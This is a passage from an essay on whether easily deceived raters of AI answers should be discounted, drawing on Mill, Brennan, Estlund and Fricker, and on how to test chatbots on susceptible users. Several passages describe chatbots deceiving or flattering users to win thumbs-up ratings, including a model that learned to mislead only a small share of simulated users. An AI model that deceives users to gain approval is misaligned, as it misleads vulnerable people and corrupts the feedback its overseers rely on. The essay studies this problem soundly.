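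| Pay for accuracy | Passing carelessness | Little effect on people who are already trying |
| A second person | Rare | Fails if both believe the same thing |
| Quotations from an AI assistant | Lasting or shared gaps in knowledge | The assistant may choose them badly or dishonestly |
| Hiding who is rating | Rare | No use when most people are susceptible |
| Verdicts from someone else | Rare or passing | Privacy, and missing context |
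| Verdicts after the outcome | Shared or passing | The outcome must be visible and correctly predicted |

A developer who doesn't know which weakness raters have could start with the cheaper experiments. If raters do much better on the same kinds of answers when rested and unhurried, the weakness is mostly temporary, and a slower schedule may be enough. If they still fail, the developer can compare their mistakes to see whether most of them fall for the same answers. Better schedules and a second opinion would do little to correct a false belief that raters share. Those raters would need outside evidence or a visible outcome. For advice like Ana's, whose harm may never become apparent, the developer would have to pay someone to test the water.

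## Whether people who are easily deceived still have a claim to be counted

A developer who protects, outvotes or screens out deceived raters treats their verdicts as errors. But raters are also members of the public who will live with the finished system. Whether discounting a rater's verdict means ignoring a mistake or ignoring the person depends on why the developer wanted the verdict.

### Two reasons to ask someone

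A rater's verdict can be evidence about what is true, and it can also express the interests and values of someone the system will affect. Being easy to deceive makes a person's verdict weaker evidence, but it doesn't make her interests matter less.

Suppose Carl is checking whether a program calculates pension payments correctly. He trusts official-looking work and approves the program because its comments are tidy. If he accepts most broken programs, the developer can discount his approval without wronging him. Carl needs correct payments as much as anyone, so he is better off if the developer listens to someone who can find the bug.

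Suppose raters are judging whether a chatbot's tone is respectful to an old person. Ruth, who is 82 and once lost money to a prize scam, reads a reply that calls her "dear" and explains twice how to open an email. She finds it condescending, and having been scammed doesn't make her a worse judge of that. A sharp 30-year-old can guess how the reply will strike her, but Ruth is the person it addresses. Others her age may like being called "dear", which is a reason to include more older raters.

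A panel chosen for accuracy could miss a complaint that is common among older people. Suppose a panel has 20 older and 80 younger raters, and 14 of the older raters and 8 of the younger ones find the tone condescending. Only 22% of the panel objects, although 70% of the older raters do. If the developer then drops half of the older raters for failing a test with deceptive answers, and those raters objected to the tone at the same 70% rate, the share of the panel objecting falls to 17%.

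Some verdicts rest on both a rater's values and a false belief. Ruth may like an investment partly because she values safety and partly because a chatbot falsely told her that she could withdraw her money at any time. The developer can separate these reasons by correcting the falsehood and asking her again.

A developer can't always find out whether a deceived rater would have preferred the truth. Suppose a widower asks a chatbot whether his wife would have lived if he had called an ambulance an hour sooner. She probably would have, but the chatbot tells him that nothing would have changed, and he presses thumbs up. His rating is worthless as evidence about medicine, but it may still reflect what he wants, since he may prefer comfort to accuracy on this subject. The developer can't ask him without revealing what the chatbot concealed. He could have said years earlier whether he would want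 the truth in such a case, but he might not have stood by that answer when the case arose.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, further divides raters' work into three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public.

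Developers need different raters for different kinds of work. Screening raters for agreement with the developer's staff, as OpenAI and Meta did, suits raters who stand in for the staff. A developer that wants evidence about facts should choose people who know the subject and may exclude those who don't. If it wants evidence about a community's views, it needs a cross-section, as in a poll, and leaving out easily deceived people would misrepresent the community. Raters with authority must also be a random or representative group, and Coyne adds that developers probably have to consent to that authority. He recommends splitting a rating task into separate questions and handling each accordingly. Carl's verdict on the program and Ruth's on the tone would then go into separate scores.

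### The argument for giving better judges more say

Philosophers have mostly debated unequal influence in connection with voting. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that educated citizens should have extra votes, an arrangement called plural voting. The argument that Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, gives for it can be set out in four steps:

1. Some decisions concern many people jointly, and some answers to them are better than others.
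2. Some people judge these matters better than others, and we can tell roughly who they are.
3. When people disagree about a joint concern, somebody has to give way, and it is less unjust for the worse judgment to give way to the better.
4. Better judges should therefore have more influence, although everyone with an interest should have some.

Mill would give the wiser person's opinion more weight only in joint concerns. He thought a person could follow her own opinion in a matter that affects only her, however much wiser someone else is. On this view, a user who enjoys flattery is entitled to it in her own conversation. But once the developer trains a model on her thumbs-up, her taste becomes a joint concern, because the model will also flatter people who believe it.

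He also thought that people are insulted by having no voice, though not necessarily by having a smaller one, and he insisted that the educated must never be able to outvote everyone else. But he would have denied the vote to people who could not read, write or do simple arithmetic, and to anyone on poor relief.

When applied to raters, Mill's argument is weakest in how it identifies the better judges. Mill suggested using occupation as a rough guide, ranking foremen above labourers and bankers above tradesmen, and giving extra votes to university graduates. Fraud research offers little support for such proxies, since schooling hardly protects people from scams. Mill also suggested a voluntary examination open to anyone, which is closer to testing raters on the work itself.

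Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, revived the debate in *Against Democracy* (2016). He defends epistocracy, a system that formally distributes political power according to competence. *Return of the Philosopher King?*, which reproduces part of a draft of the book, lists several forms. In one, a lottery selects citizens, who may vote only after taking part in competence-building exercises. In another, everybody votes and takes a quiz on basic political knowledge, and the government weights their votes by the results. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, similarly defends combining the widest possible suffrage with votes weighted by competence.

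In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan imagines a jury that ignores the trial and convicts the defendant. He argues that the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict and that the state would wrong the defendant by enforcing it. He generalises this into a "competence principle" that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. Voters help make such decisions for others, so he concludes that incompetent voters should not have that power.

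Brennan's principle fits raters imperfectly, because force is part of what makes his juries unjust and nobody forces people to use a chatbot. Still, Ana's approval could lead a model to tell a family with lead pipes to boil their water, and that danger is a good reason not to rely on her about lead. The principle applies to single decisions as well as to people. If a jury decides every case but one competently, Brennan would set aside only the bad verdict. A developer who followed him on this point would try to identify the answers Ana misjudges before removing her from the panel.

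### Expertise, authority and hidden bias

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which they are, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* points out that a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund adds that even if Catholics or economists were right about what the laws should be, that wouldn't make them legitimate bosses over everyone else. He holds that a claim to expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept it.

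Brennan replies that he doesn't need to make experts bosses, only to show that incompetent people should not be bosses over others. This is a fair answer to Estlund's slogan, but on a panel of raters the difference between empowering experts and limiting the incompetent is small, because taking influence from Ana gives Ben a larger share.

Weighting raters on questions of fact mostly avoids the fallacy. Giving Ben more weight on lead treats him as a good source on what boiling does, and nobody has to obey him. But if the developer let Ben decide what counts as respectful to Ruth because he had done well on chemistry questions, unrelated knowledge would give him power over how a system treats her.

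Estlund's second objection, in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, is that better-informed people may also share biases. He grants that a good education helps people to govern wisely, but if the people who sought education were also more racist than others, their racism might cancel the benefit. One could correct for race, class and gender by choosing a representative sample of the educated, then correct for religion, and so on. But some biases would remain that nobody can measure, and perhaps others that nobody has thought of.

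He argues only that a reasonable person could suspect the educated would govern worse, not that they would. In his view, unequal power needs a justification to which no one could reasonably object. Brennan accepts a requirement of this kind but thinks universal suffrage is the greater injustice.

In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), Brennan answers that democracies have the same problem, because richer and otherwise advantaged people vote more. In *Schleisser contra Brennan on Epistocracy, Sort Of*, he describes his favourite proposal, which is to weight votes by demonstrated knowledge while correcting statistically for demographic influences. But a statistical correction needs data on the trait it corrects for, so it can't remove the unmeasured biases that worry Estlund.

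*Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, by Ingham and Wiens, shows that selecting people for competence can produce a worse group of judges even when competence always helps. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may have a higher average risk than people who don't, because those at risk are the ones who take them. The same could happen with raters if a course on spotting AI errors raised anyone's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but the people who enrolled would otherwise be right only 60% of the time, while everyone else was right 75% of the time. Those who completed the course would then be right 70% of the time, so a developer who hired only them would get less accurate raters than one who hired only people who hadn't taken it.

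Ingham and Wiens conclude that we have no reason to expect competent voters to vote better, since nobody can directly measure who votes correctly. Developers can avoid this objection by counting raters' mistakes on questions with known answers, which measures accuracy itself rather than a trait that is supposed to produce it. The objection becomes serious again when a developer applies those scores to questions that nobody can check. The best scorers might mostly be graduates who prefer long, cautious answers, and they might share a blind spot that the test didn't cover.

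Estlund's argument also limits the case for counting Ruth's judgment. He rejects giving victims of injustice extra votes on the ground that they understand justice better, since suffering may also distort judgment. Old people may likewise have no special insight into respect in general. Ruth's claim is stronger if it rests on the fact that the chatbot is talking to her.

### When discounting a rater is an injustice

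Miranda Fricker's work on credibility offers another way to judge a developer's decision. In the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father, whom Ripley has deceived, dismisses her suspicion as "female intuition". He misses her warning because of his prejudice about who is worth listening to.

In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) uses the title term for cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her central example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, although the evidence shows that he could not have caused the injuries. In her view, hearers are obliged to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth.

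Underestimating someone is therefore not enough for testimonial injustice. Fricker imagines a philosopher who wrongly takes a colleague for a medical doctor and so gives the colleague's opinion on ethics too little weight. This is an innocent error. Even if it came from a careless web search, Fricker would not call it testimonial injustice, because nothing ethically bad lies behind it.

By this standard, a developer can justly give less weight to a rater who accepted many deceptive answers in a relevant test, provided the lower weight applies only to similar questions. Excluding everyone over 70 because "old people believe anything" is plainly unjust, and it is also bad policy because age poorly predicts who judges AI answers well.

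A developer might instead rely on a real but weak statistical difference. Fricker accepts that hearers need stereotypes as rules of thumb and that some stereotypes are reliable. But the link between age and fraud losses is so weak that it would justify a tiny adjustment at most. A developer who disqualifies people because of their age gives older raters less credibility than the evidence supports. That is an injustice in Fricker's sense if it came from prejudice rather than poor statistics. Mill suggests a safeguard for either case. He thought a privilege based on general presumptions would be unjust if it excluded people who could prove their ability directly, so a developer who uses any group average should let each person take the test.

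Suppose a program gives Ruth a low weight because she failed a test with fake investment offers, then applies the same weight to her verdict on the chatbot's tone. She gets less credibility than she deserves, but if nobody involved is prejudiced, Fricker's account would class this as a mistake rather than testimonial injustice, even though the result for Ruth is the same. If she complains and the staff dismiss her as a gullible old woman, the case becomes one of testimonial injustice too.

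### Why developers need to hear from susceptible people

Another argument for including susceptible people doesn't depend on how well they judge:

1. A widely used chatbot will talk to people who are easy to deceive.
2. Its behaviour with other people may not show how it behaves with them.
3. Developers tend to overlook the interests of people they never hear from.
4. Developers should therefore involve susceptible people in training or checking the system.

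The experiment in which a chatbot learned to mislead only 2% of its simulated users supports the second step. Mill's argument about voting supports the third. He argued that rulers have to consider voters' wishes but can choose whether to consider anyone else's, and that even honest rulers are usually too busy to consider the wishes of people who can't vote. He compared people without votes to the audience in a courtroom, where the lawyers direct their arguments at the jury.

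Feedback training has a similar effect, since it fits a model to the judgments of the people who give the feedback. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of bias when those people over-represent some demographic groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) varied who gave the feedback, which rating scale they used and how conflicting ratings were combined, and found that these choices changed how the trained models behaved.

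Mill's comparison has a limit, because raters can't remove a developer the way voters can remove a government. Including susceptible people gives the developer information but doesn't give those people much power. The argument also doesn't settle which task they should be given, and the wrong one could leave them worse off. If they judge whether answers are true and approve deceptive ones, their verdicts will help train a system that deceives people like them.

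### Verdicts and preferences

Easily deceived people could supply verdicts for training, state their preferences, or help a developer test whether a system deceives them. When they judge facts, their measured accuracy should determine how much their verdicts count, as it should for anyone else. Mill called this having one's opinion "counted at its worth, though not at more than its worth".

The preferences of people who are easily deceived should count as much as other people's. Ruth can say how blunt she wants a chatbot to be and how much detail she wants. She can also decide, while she is calm, how it should treat her when she isn't. She might want it to question any request to buy gift cards, even if she insists that the request is genuine. That protection would come from her own instructions rather than from a developer's decision that she can't be trusted.

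Recent writing on whose values AI systems should follow mostly concerns what to do when those values conflict. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system is always aligned with somebody in particular, so it can work well for its developer and badly for the people it affects. He objects that current training fits models to average preferences, which erases legitimate differences. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that value conflicts should stay visible when the facts can't resolve them, and *PluriHarms* (2026) criticises treating disagreement about harm as noise.

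In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed three ways for a model to respect such differences. It could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or match the spread of opinion in a population.

These proposals suit Ruth's disagreement with a younger rater about tone, but applying them to Ana's disagreement with Ben about lead would do harm. A model that matched the spread of public opinion would sometimes tell people to boil their water, and one that adopted each user's perspective could confirm a delusion. Presenting only reasonable answers is safer, but somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable. Before preserving a disagreement, a developer should check whether it persists when both sides have the same facts.

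### Testing for deception on people who are easily deceived

In a test for deception, a person's susceptibility is the reason to include her. The developer wants to know whether the system leads her to believe something false, and isn't relying on her to be right.

An ordinary sample contains too few easily deceived people to reliably show whether a chatbot deceives them. Suppose 2% of users are highly susceptible, and a chatbot deceives one in ten of them and nobody else. A trial with 500 randomly chosen users would include about ten susceptible people, and there is a 35% chance that the chatbot would deceive none of them. If the developer recruited 100 susceptible people instead, it could expect the chatbot to deceive about ten. The developer would need to recruit real people, because AI imitations of them make too few mistakes.

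Consent is difficult because telling people which answers are false would spoil the test. The Chicago researchers sent their fake government letters without warning. A developer could instead ask people beforehand to agree to receive some false answers at unstated times, and could correct each one soon afterwards. But someone who is easily deceived may also agree too easily, especially if a friendly recruiter with an official letterhead assures her that the study is safe. Someone with no stake in the study should explain it, give her time to decide and ask her to describe in her own words what will happen. If dementia prevents her from understanding this, her own agreement isn't enough.

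Even if the developer sincerely believes that the test will protect people like her, that belief doesn't replace her consent, for the reason Estlund gives about doctors.

The test can also harm her. She may go on believing a false claim about medicine after the researchers have corrected it, or feel ashamed when she learns that a machine deceived her. Testing her with harmless invented facts would reduce this danger but reveal less about how the chatbot behaves when she is frightened or in debt. The results are also dangerous because they amount to a list of people who are easy to deceive and what deceived them. Mail scammers already keep track of who has paid, and a model trained on such a list could learn which tricks work on whom. The developer should keep this list out of the training data and store names separately or not at all.

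A developer could avoid all these difficulties by not running the test. Susceptible people would then use the chatbot after its release without having agreed to be deceived, and nobody would tell them afterwards which answers were false.
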